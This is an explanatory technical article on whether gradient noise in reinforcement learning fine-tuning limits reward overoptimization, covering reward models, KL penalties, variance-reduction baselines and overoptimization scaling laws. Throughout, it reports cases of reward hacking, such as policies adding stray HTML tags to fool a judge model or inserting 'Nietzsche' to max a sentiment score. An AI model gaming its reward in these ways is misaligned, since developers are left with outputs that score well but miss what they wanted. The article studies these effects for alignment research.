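# Does gradient noise protect against reward overoptimization in fine-tuning?

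## Reward models, noisy gradients and the claim that noise protects

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in building a language model. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and a training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores contain errors, so the model can learn to give bad responses that score well. The parameter changes are also noisy, because the algorithm calculates each one from a limited sample of responses.

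Developers usually try to reduce both reward model errors and gradient noise. But one argument is that the noise limits the harm from the errors, because noisy training may fail to settle into the narrow, odd behaviours that a flawed reward model scores too highly. If that is right, techniques that make parameter updates less noisy, which developers adopt to train more efficiently, also speed up the learning of those behaviours.

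### Policies, rewards and updates

The model being trained is called the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ are its parameters. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, and the responses used in training are sampled from that distribution.

Something must then turn each response into a number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which of the two they prefer, and train a second model to predict the answers. This *reward model* is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score $r(x,y)$. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference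 between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, a person is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one. If one scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is about 0.88. To fit the scores, developers minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the collected pairs, where $y_c$ is the response the person chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. The data therefore constrain the scores only for responses similar to those people compared, and the reward model extrapolates to the rest.

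Scores can also come from sources other than reward models. In mathematics and programming, developers often use checkable rewards, in which a rule compares the final answer with the known answer or a program runs a set of tests. They can also prompt another language model to grade each response. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call all of these scores the *proxy reward*, which training maximizes. The *gold reward* is a score that stands for what the developers really want, and researchers use it only to evaluate the policy, not to train it.

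Training aims to raise the expected proxy reward, and the *policy gradient* is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. Computing this direction exactly would take a sum over every possible response, so algorithms estimate it from samples. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, makes the following update for a sampled response:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

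The last factor is the direction that makes $y$ more likely, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. $b(x)$ is a *baseline*, for instance the average score of other responses to the same prompt. Responses that score above the baseline become more likely, and the rest become less likely. The baseline does not depend on the response being scored, so it leaves the average update unchanged, but a well-chosen baseline makes individual updates vary much less.

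*Gradient noise* is the random difference between such an estimate and the true gradient of the proxy reward. An estimator with no noise would follow that gradient exactly, even where the proxy reward is wrong. The argument that noise protects against overoptimization starts from this fact.

### When the score and the goal come apart

An *exploit* is a behaviour that the proxy reward scores higher than the gold reward warrants, and *reward hacking* is learning exploits. Ackermann and colleagues saw a clear case when they trained a small model on school mathematics problems with another language model as judge. The policy began producing superfluous brackets and new HTML tags, and the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy on test problems fell.

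Most exploits look less strange. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, name padding, flattery and authoritative formatting among the habits that reward models overrate. They also argue that checkable rewards are not safe, contrary to common belief, because a rule that checks only the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a guess with invented reasoning.

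Over a training run, exploits show up as *reward overoptimization*, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of human raters, which let them track both rewards at once.

Overoptimization resembles overfitting, but Lambert separates the two. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, by the same measure, whereas an overoptimized model earns more proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones, and the flaw is in the proxy reward itself. The difference matters because the theory that noise improves training comes from work on overfitting. A method that made the proxy reward generalize perfectly from training prompts to new prompts could make exploits generalize just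 as well.

### The penalty that many recipes have dropped

The standard defence against exploits limits how far the policy may move from where it started. The measure of distance is the *KL divergence* (Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the policy and a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

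The KL divergence between the policy and the reference is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows when the policy often produces responses that the reference rarely would. A *KL penalty* subtracts $\beta$ times this divergence from the reward. The reasoning is that a reward model is most reliable on responses like those in its training data, which typically came from the reference policy or something close to it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call a fixed divergence budget the consensus recipe against overoptimization, and Lambert reports that most RLHF systems still use a KL penalty.

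Several reasoning projects that train on checkable rewards have instead removed the penalty. Lambert names Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN, and gives two reasons: training runs had grown longer, with more to gain from moving far from the starting model, and the rewards seemed harder to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues add GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, but note that the Kimi team kept the penalty for stability. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) attributes the omission instead to clipping, which already limits how much a single update can change the policy.

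One weakness of the penalty is that it does not depend on whether a response is correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that it guarantees a low rate of hacking only when the reference policy rarely hacks and the permitted divergence is small. The penalty can also hold back real learning. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a stronger penalty cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 and undid the suppression of hacking that training had produced on its own.

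Still, a recipe without the penalty has no explicit restraint on exploitation. Some restraint may come from *implicit regularization*, a preference for some solutions over others that arises from the training algorithm rather than the stated objective. There are signs of such effects in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues observed that their algorithm, proximal policy optimization, discourages large departures from the most recent version of the policy, and that this seemed to produce less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did. They could not explain why. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) attributes hacking partly to the path of the updates, and reports that anchoring them to a trusted direction delays it substantially. Lambert describes research in which reinforcement learning, among many policies that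 solve a new task, tends to reach one close to the original model. The researchers attributed this to the policy learning from its own samples, so the finding does not directly support the claim that gradient noise protects against overoptimization. Noise would be an attractive further restraint because it is already present in every run.

### The case for protection

The argument needs one more pair of terms. A maximum of the reward is *sharp* if the reward falls quickly when the parameters shift a little, and *flat* if it falls slowly. The case then runs as follows:

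1. Policy-gradient estimates are noisy enough to affect where training ends up.
2. Noise of this kind steers training towards flat maxima, or towards simple solutions.
3. Exploits are sharp maxima, so noise keeps training away from them more than it keeps training away from real improvements.
4. Therefore, lower variance in the estimates leads to more exploitation.

Gradient estimates are well known to be noisy. Lambert calls high variance a common problem of the basic method, since each estimate comes from a small set of sampled responses, and the problem is worse when rewards are sparse and most scores are 0 or 1. It is less obvious whether the estimates are noisy enough to protect against overoptimization, because random errors partly cancel over a large batch and again over thousands of updates.

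A short calculation shows why noise might favour flat maxima. Let $g$ be the true gradient of the expected proxy reward, $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives (its curvature) and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the noise. If the estimate is right on average, one update with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the expected proxy reward by approximately

$$\alpha \lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\Big(g^\top H g + \operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)\Big)$$

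At the top of a peak, $g$ is zero, so only the term with $\Sigma$ remains, and the negative curvature makes that term a loss. The loss grows with the variance of the noise and the sharpness of the peak, so noise moves a run off a sharp peak more easily than off a flat one of the same height. This argument covers a single step near a single peak and does not establish that a whole run will end somewhere flat.

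The noise in this calculation does not change the objective, but the noise in a related method can. Participants in the forum discussion *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* considered a method that scores many randomly perturbed copies of a model and moves the parameters towards the copies that do well. One participant first objected that this merely estimates the usual gradient in another way, and so should lead to just as much reward hacking. The same participant then conceded that large perturbations change the objective to the average reward over a neighbourhood of the parameters, which favours wide basins. Ordinary gradient noise has no such built-in preference, so if it avoids sharp peaks, it must do so by affecting the path that training takes.

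The forum post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* gives an intuitive argument for the premise that exploits are sharp. It argues that good writing depends on an intricate pattern of word choices, so slightly changing the frequency of a few words should not improve it dramatically. If such a change does raise the reward dramatically, the policy has probably found an error in the reward. The post illustrates this with GPT-2, a small, early language model. The reward for positive sentiment went no higher than about 0.5, except that any text containing the word "Nietzsche" received 1.0. After ordinary training, 85% of the model's texts contained the word. Ackermann and colleagues make a similar claim about reward hacking in general, that it often corresponds to sharp maxima.

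The post itself points out a gap in this defence. A peak in reward is sharp among policies if slightly changing the probabilities of words greatly changes the reward. But gradient noise acts on parameters, and the mapping from parameters to probabilities is so complicated that a peak that is sharp in one space need not be sharp in the other.

Other exploits are not sharp, even among policies. A reward model that overrates length may give a little extra for every added sentence, so the reward rises gradually with no sudden drop. A sceptic in the forum discussion objected more generally that exploits are not a natural category from the standpoint of the reward function, so there is little reason to expect them all to share a simple geometric property such as sensitivity to perturbation. Ackermann and colleagues allow that a proxy reward could have maxima that are flat and wrong, although they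 did not find any. Near such a maximum, a preference for flatness would make overoptimization worse.

### Slower exploitation or a better policy

"More exploitation" can mean two different things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Noise may only slow exploitation. The noisy run would then gain less proxy reward per update and reach the exploits later, but its policy would be no better than a quiet run's at the same proxy reward. Alternatively, noise may lead to a better policy, with higher gold reward than a quiet run at the same proxy reward. We can distinguish these cases with the *proxy-gold curve*, which plots gold reward against proxy reward over a run. The noisy run follows the same curve more slowly if noise only delays exploitation, but has a higher curve if noise improves the policy.

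Suppose a low-noise run reaches its best gold reward, 0.7, after 200 updates, when its proxy reward is 1.0. By 400 updates, its proxy reward has risen to 2.0 and its gold reward has fallen to 0.4. A noisier run takes 400 updates to reach a proxy reward of 1.0. If its gold reward is then 0.7, noise looks protective when the runs are compared at 400 updates, but stopping the low-noise run at 200 updates would have given the same result in half the updates. If its gold reward is instead 0.9, the noisier run has done better than the low-noise run could have at any stopping point.

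Noise can delay overoptimization just by slowing the rise in proxy reward, either through the loss term above or because developers have to choose a lower learning rate. Delay alone does no more than early stopping. A better policy, with a higher proxy-gold curve, would do more, but it requires a much stronger assumption, that noise holds training back from exploits more than from real improvements. That assumption rests entirely on the premises about flatness and sharpness.

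A restraint can easily pass the weaker test and fail the stronger one, as the KL penalty did in experiments by Gao and colleagues. The penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, and its effect on gold reward was equivalent to early stopping. The gap between proxy and gold reward was larger with the penalty than without it. They warned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings, but it shows that a slower run is not enough evidence that a method is safer.

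How optimization is measured matters particularly when comparing runs with different amounts of gradient noise. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy increase its KL divergence without affecting either reward. Random drift from noisy updates could well include such changes, in which case a comparison at equal KL divergence would count the drift as optimization. Comparing runs by number of updates has a different flaw, because doubling the batch size makes each update less noisy but also doubles the number of responses it uses. The larger batch can therefore reach an exploit in fewer updates but still need more samples.

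Delay has some value when a team trains for a fixed number of updates and cannot measure gold reward to decide when to stop. Noisier gradients will then produce a policy that exploits the reward model less. But the policy will also have learned less of what the team wanted, and a shorter run would have produced much the same policy with less computation.

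## Where gradient noise comes from and how large it is

Gradient noise can protect against overoptimization only if policy-gradient estimates are noisy enough to affect where training ends up. Their noise depends on the number of responses used for each update, the baseline, and how much the policy's responses still vary. The learning rate then determines how far the noise moves the parameters.

### Prompts, responses and random scores

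Each update uses a random batch of prompts, and the policy samples responses to each one. A batch with many geometry problems gives a different gradient from one with many algebra problems. Even for a single problem, the gradient estimate changes with how many of the sampled answers are right.

Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, separate these contributions exactly for a common estimator. The algorithm draws $m$ prompts and $G$ responses to each, and the baseline for each response is the average score of the other $G-1$ responses to the same prompt. The expected squared distance between the estimated and the true gradient is then

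$$\frac{c_1}{m} + \frac{c_2}{mG} + \frac{c_3}{mG(G-1)}$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs from prompt to prompt. The constant $c_2$ measures the noise that sampling responses would still cause if the algorithm knew each prompt's expected score, and $c_3$ measures the extra noise from estimating that score from a few other responses. Adding prompts shrinks all three terms, but adding responses per prompt shrinks only the last two.

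Gong and colleagues estimated these constants for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on five sets of problems. In every case, $c_3$ was about equal to $c_2$ and 7 to 507 times as large as $c_1$. With eight responses per prompt, these ratios imply that the choice of prompts causes about half of the squared error when the task is converting numbers between bases, but only about 1% on DAPO-Math-17k, a large set of mathematics problems. The estimates cover only the last four layers of each network, so these proportions are approximate.

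The scores can also be random. A judge model that samples its verdicts may grade the same response differently each time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, calls an error random if it depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the response, such as its format. Suppose a grader randomly accepts wrong responses with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones with probability $\rho^-$. The expected score of a correct response then exceeds that of a wrong one by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ instead of 1. The true gradient keeps its direction but shrinks by that factor, so the noise becomes larger relative to the signal.

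Training can still work when many of the rewards are wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards flipped on 40% of the training questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. A different model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were flipped, so tolerance varies by model.

### Reward errors, entropy and reward variance

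Systematic errors in the proxy reward are part of its true gradient rather than gradient noise, so averaging over more responses does not remove them. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". Training drove accuracy down to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a controlled study of such errors, found that a checker's initial error rate does not fully explain how training turns out. The outcome also depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors.

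*Policy entropy* measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible responses. Gradient noise is random error in the gradient estimate, and even a high-entropy policy would have none if an algorithm could sum over every response. The two are still connected, because sampling from a spread-out policy creates noise, and noise can cause a policy to lose entropy.

*Reward variance*, the spread of scores among the responses to one prompt, contributes to both the noise and the signal in the gradient. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The size of GRPO's gradient is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so prompts whose responses all score the same contribute nothing. A reward with more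 spread can therefore speed up training even though it also makes the gradient estimates noisier.

### A policy with two responses

The noise is easy to calculate in a very small example with one prompt and two possible responses. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the better response with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. This is the two-option case of the softmax function, which language models use to turn their outputs into word probabilities. The better response gets reward $r_1$ and the worse one gets $r_0$, so the reward gap is $D = r_1 - r_0$.

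The expected reward is $r_0 + pD$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, so the true gradient is $p(1-p)D$.

REINFORCE estimates this gradient from one sampled response. The derivative of the log-probability is $1-p$ for the better response and $-p$ for the worse one. With baseline $b$, the estimate is therefore

$$\hat g = \begin{cases} (r_1 - b)(1-p) & \text{with probability } p \\ -(r_0 - b)\,p & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

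The average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities, is $p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0) = p(1-p)D$. The baseline cancels. For a quantity that takes only two values, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the distance between them, which here gives

$$\mathrm{SD}(\hat g) = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big|(1-p)\,r_1 + p\,r_0 - b\big|$$

Now let the rewards be 1 and 0 and let $p = 0.1$. The true gradient is 0.09, and the baseline has a large effect on the noise:

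| Baseline | Estimate after the better response | Estimate after the worse response | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($b=0$) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Mean reward ($b=0.1$) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| $b=0.9$ | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

With no baseline, nine samples in ten change nothing and the tenth changes the parameter by ten times the correct amount. Subtracting the mean reward helps only a little. With a baseline of 0.9, either response gives exactly the right update. This exactness is particular to the example, because with many possible responses a single baseline usually cannot make all the updates agree. It also requires scores without random error. If each score carried independent random error with variance $s^2$, the estimate would have additional variance $s^2p(1-p)$, which no baseline could remove.

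As the policy becomes deterministic, $p$ approaches 0 or 1 and the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ approaches zero, so the noise vanishes. But the true gradient shrinks faster, which makes the noise larger relative to it. With the mean-reward baseline, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.24 when $p$ is 0.1, which is 2.7 times the gradient, and 0.10 when $p$ is 0.99, which is about 10 times the gradient.

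Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, studied control problems where the policy draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution. There too, the ratio of noise to signal typically grew as the policy approached the optimum, sometimes without limit. The absolute noise disappears in the softmax example, but it can grow with a Gaussian policy because narrowing the distribution makes the derivative of its log-probability larger.

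The difference matters because absolute noise is what moves a policy off a peak. Once a language model responds to a prompt with the same exploit almost every time, its samples for that prompt produce almost no gradient noise. Noise from other prompts may still disturb the behaviour, since all prompts share the same parameters. If it doesn't, gradient noise can only protect against the exploit earlier in training, while the policy still varies its responses.

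### How algorithms lower the variance

The simplest way to reduce the noise is to use a larger batch. Averaging $n$ independent estimates divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so halving the noise takes four times as many responses. In the example without a baseline, reducing the noise to a tenth of the gradient would take 900 responses.

Baselines cost less, and most of the differences between current algorithms' variance-reduction schemes come down to which baseline they subtract:

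| Method | Baseline for a response |
|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | None |
| Proximal policy optimization (PPO) | Expected score as predicted by a *critic*, a second network that trains alongside the policy |
| ReMax | Score of the response the policy gives when it always picks the likeliest next word |
| GRPO | Mean score of all responses to the same prompt |
| REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) | Mean score of the other responses to the same prompt |
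| Shrinkage baseline | Mix of the leave-one-out mean for the prompt and the mean for the rest of the batch |
| Variance-minimizing baseline | Mean score, weighted by the squared gradient of each response's log-probability |

A critic takes memory and computation, and is hard to train for long pieces of reasoning. DeepSeek's GRPO replaces it with the mean score of a group of responses to the same prompt. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that with large groups this works as well as knowing the true expected score for every prompt. Groups need not be very large. Gong and colleagues found $c_3$ about equal to $c_2$, so estimating the baseline from a group of eight adds only about one-seventh to the variance from sampling responses, whereas a group of two doubles it.

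If the total number of responses is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Gong and colleagues show that the error is smallest at a group size of $G = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$, which is about 4 for their base-conversion problems and about 24 for DAPO-Math-17k. Changing the group size changes more than the noise, though, because a larger group is also more likely to contain both good and bad responses, and the policy learns nothing from a prompt without both.

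The mean reward of a small group of responses is unreliable, so the shrinkage baseline in *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) combines it with the mean reward from the other prompts in the batch. Both means exclude the response being scored, so the gradient stays correct on average.

Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025) prove in *OBLR-PO* that the weighted mean in the last row of the table is the baseline that minimizes the variance. The ordinary mean can leave more noise even when it is known exactly, as the two-response example showed. In that example, the better response has probability 0.1 and squared derivative 0.81, while the worse one has probability 0.9 and squared derivative 0.01. The weighted mean is therefore $0.081/(0.081+0.009) = 0.9$, the baseline that removed all the noise.

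Computing a separate gradient for every response would take a lot of compute in a large model. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) approximates the weights from probabilities the model has already calculated. A token (a word or piece of a word) that the model was nearly certain to choose gets a weight close to zero. The method also lets the baseline change from one token to the next, because noise accumulates as a response gets longer. On mathematics problems with rule-based rewards, it performed about as well with 4 responses per prompt as with 32, and used 66% to 68% fewer tokens.

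Another approach reuses an earlier, more accurate gradient. Zhang and Gu (2025), in *Revisiting Variance Reduction In Policy Gradients for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, propose saving a snapshot of the policy at intervals and estimating its gradient from a large batch. Each later update uses a small batch to compute two gradients, one for the current policy and one for the snapshot, with weights that correct for the difference between the two policies. The algorithm subtracts the snapshot's small-batch gradient from the current policy's and adds the result to the snapshot's large-batch gradient. The two small-batch gradients share much of their sampling error, and the subtraction removes the shared part. The benefit fades as the policy moves away from the snapshot.

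### How large the noise is in practice

The best-known early measurements come from *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), which studied simulated robots learning to walk and hop. A typical update used a gradient estimated from about 2,000 state-action pairs. Ilyas and colleagues compared such estimates with each other and with a near-exact gradient computed from ten million pairs. The estimates were often only weakly correlated with each other, and their correlation with the near-exact gradient was sometimes zero or negative. The estimates got worse as training went on, yet the agents kept improving.

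Their work also suggests that modest changes in variance can have a large effect on reward. A critic reduced the variance only slightly at the usual sample size, but agents trained without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward than agents with one. Those agents were small networks that learned from scratch, so the numbers do not apply to language models, which start reinforcement learning with most of their abilities in place.

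A standard way to put noise and signal on one scale is to ask how large a batch must be for the two to be equal. The average squared length of a gradient estimate from $n$ responses is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat g_n \rVert^2 = \lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{V}{n}$$

where $g$ is the true gradient and $V$ is the variance of a single-response estimate. The *gradient noise scale* is $V/\lVert g \rVert^2$, the batch size at which noise and signal contribute equally. In the two-response example it is 9 with no baseline. Measuring the squared length at two batch sizes gives two equations for the two unknowns. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) used this method for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, and compared batches of 1 and 64.

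The most informative measurements for reinforcement learning come from an August 2026 Tencent study, *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, by Li, Wang and colleagues. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems, using eight responses per prompt and varying the number of prompts per update from 64 to 4,096. If a gradient estimate were pure noise, its length would be inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, which gives a slope of $-0.5$ on a log-log plot. The measured slope was $-0.468$ between 64 and 1,024 prompts. A second set of runs, with PPO and a different model, gave $-0.471$ over batches of 256 to 2,048 responses.

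The decline slowed at the largest batch sizes. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts multiplied the length by 0.823, whereas pure noise would have given 0.707. Putting these figures into the equation above gives a noise scale of roughly 3,700 prompts, or 30,000 responses. At that scale, the slope for the smaller batches should be about $-0.46$, which is close to the measured slope. At 128 prompts, the study's reference setting, the noise would be about five times as long as the true gradient.

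These figures are rough because the study reports median lengths rather than average squared lengths, and it describes the gradient's length as only an indirect proxy for variance. The calculation also fails for the PPO runs, where the decline stopped too abruptly to fit the equation. But the slopes leave little doubt that noise makes up most of a typical update.

Noise matters less over a whole run than in a single update, because random errors partly cancel while the signal adds up. The reference run took 120 updates to reach its target accuracy. If the true gradient and the step size had stayed the same throughout, the accumulated noise would have been about half as long as the accumulated signal. In a real run the gradient keeps changing, so the signal adds up to less and the noise is larger relative to it.

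### Learning rate and batch size act together

The effect of noise on the parameters depends on the learning rate as well as the variance. Most language-model training uses the Adam optimizer, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. When noise dominates, that size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a batch of $n$ responses, so the random part of each update is about as large as the learning rate $\alpha$ whatever the batch size, and the useful part is proportional to $\alpha\sqrt{n}$.

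A run with batch size $n$ and learning rate $\alpha$ that uses $N$ responses in total makes $N/n$ updates. Its useful progress is proportional to $\alpha N/\sqrt{n}$, and the variance of its accumulated noise is proportional to $\alpha^2 N/n$. If the learning rate rises with the square root of the batch size, larger batches give fewer, more accurate updates but leave total progress and accumulated noise unchanged.

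Li, Wang and colleagues followed this square-root rule. From 64 to 1,024 prompts, accuracy followed nearly the same curve when they plotted it against the total number of responses. They also recorded how long several runs took to reach 77% accuracy on two mathematics competitions:

| Prompts per update | Learning rate ($\times 10^{-6}$) | Updates needed | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.00 | 120 | 123,000 |
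| 256 | 1.41 | 60 | 123,000 |
| 1,024 | 2.83 | 15 | 123,000 |
| 2,048 | 4.00 | 12 | 197,000 |
| 256 | 1.00 (not raised) | 100 | 205,000 |

The variance of each gradient estimate was about 16 times lower for the largest of these batches than for the smallest, but the learning rate was four times higher, which roughly restored the noise that the larger batches had removed. The matching curves therefore don't show whether less noise would change the outcome. Runs with the same accuracy may also have learned different policies, according to the study.

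The last row comes closer to such a test. Doubling the batch without raising the learning rate cut the number of updates needed to reach the target from 120 to 100, and the random part of each update stayed about the same size. The run therefore accumulated about a sixth less noise variance than the reference run, but it needed 67% more responses. The reduction in noise is small, and the study measured accuracy but not the gap between proxy and gold reward, so it cannot show whether the run with less noise exploited its reward more.

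The same study found that the total number of responses mattered more than how they were divided among prompts. Using 64 prompts with 16 responses each gave curves and gradient lengths similar to those from 128 prompts with 8 each. This fits the measurements by Gong and colleagues, whose constants for DAPO-Math-17k, the source of the Tencent training problems, imply that the two arrangements should differ by only about 5% in squared error.

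Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the learning rate from theory. For plain gradient ascent, they derive a learning rate proportional to $n\rho/(1+n\rho)$, where $n$ is the batch size and $\rho$ is the signal-to-noise ratio for a single response. When noise dominates, the recommended rate rises in proportion to the batch size, and it levels off once the estimates are accurate. It also rises when a better baseline increases $\rho$. A developer who adopts a lower-variance estimator and follows this rule will therefore take larger steps, which bring back some of the noise. The claim that lower variance leads to more exploitation therefore has to specify whether the learning rate stays fixed.

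Gradient noise can change how a run ends. Li, Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with several baselines. Runs that used ordinary group means as the baseline improved for hundreds of updates, then their gradients suddenly grew and their accuracy collapsed. The run with the token-level baseline remained stable, and its best score on a 2025 competition was 30.3%, compared with 25.3% for GRPO. This supports the premise that gradient noise is large enough to matter, but here the noise destroyed useful behaviour. The collapse is not evidence that noise steers a policy away from exploits, because a rule checked the final answers and the study did not look for exploits.

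## How overoptimization is measured, and what noise does to the measurement

To test whether gradient noise protects against exploits, researchers must measure how far each run has overoptimized. They usually plot gold reward against the KL divergence from the initial policy, as Gao and colleagues did. This works well for comparing reward models under a single training algorithm, but badly for comparing runs with different amounts of gradient noise, because noise alone increases the KL divergence.

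### A reward model in place of human raters

Tracking gold reward through a whole run would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses, labelled the one with the higher gold reward in each pair as preferred, and used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy and scored the same responses with the gold model.

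Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the initial policy's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. The gold model defines quality in this setup, so the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble people.

### Best-of-n, an optimizer without gradients

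Gao and colleagues optimized each proxy with PPO and, separately, with *best-of-n* sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger $n$ means stronger optimization. Best-of-n never changes the model's parameters, so it has no gradient and no gradient noise.

Best-of-n sampling can overoptimize a proxy reward without training the policy. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response with the highest proxy reward out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The top response out of 100 described a tornado, and had a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and the top response out of 30,000 had a higher gold reward than "A sponge". But averaged over many prompts, gold reward rises smoothly with $n$ and then falls.

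The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula. Rank all possible responses by proxy reward, and let $u$ be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the initial policy $u$ is uniform, and the best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is then

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 3.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for $n = 100$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. It is accurate when every response is so unlikely that the $n$ draws rarely include the same one twice. With only two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

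### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had found that reward rose roughly linearly with $d$. They reasoned that a small change to the policy changes the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size.

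Gold reward follows such a line only at first. Gao and colleagues found that these two formulas fit its rise and fall:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. They are unrelated to the learning rate and the KL penalty, which use the same letters. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They expect the reinforcement learning formula to fail near the start of training, where it has an infinite slope.

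Gold reward peaks where the derivative of $R$ is zero. For best-of-n, the condition $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d = 0$ gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, and that $\alpha = 0.45$ and $\beta = 0.15$ for reinforcement learning. These values are invented, but they give curves of the kind that Gao and colleagues observed:

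| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.69 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 55 | 7.4 | out of reach | 1.11 (peak) |
| 144 | 12 | out of reach | 0.93 |

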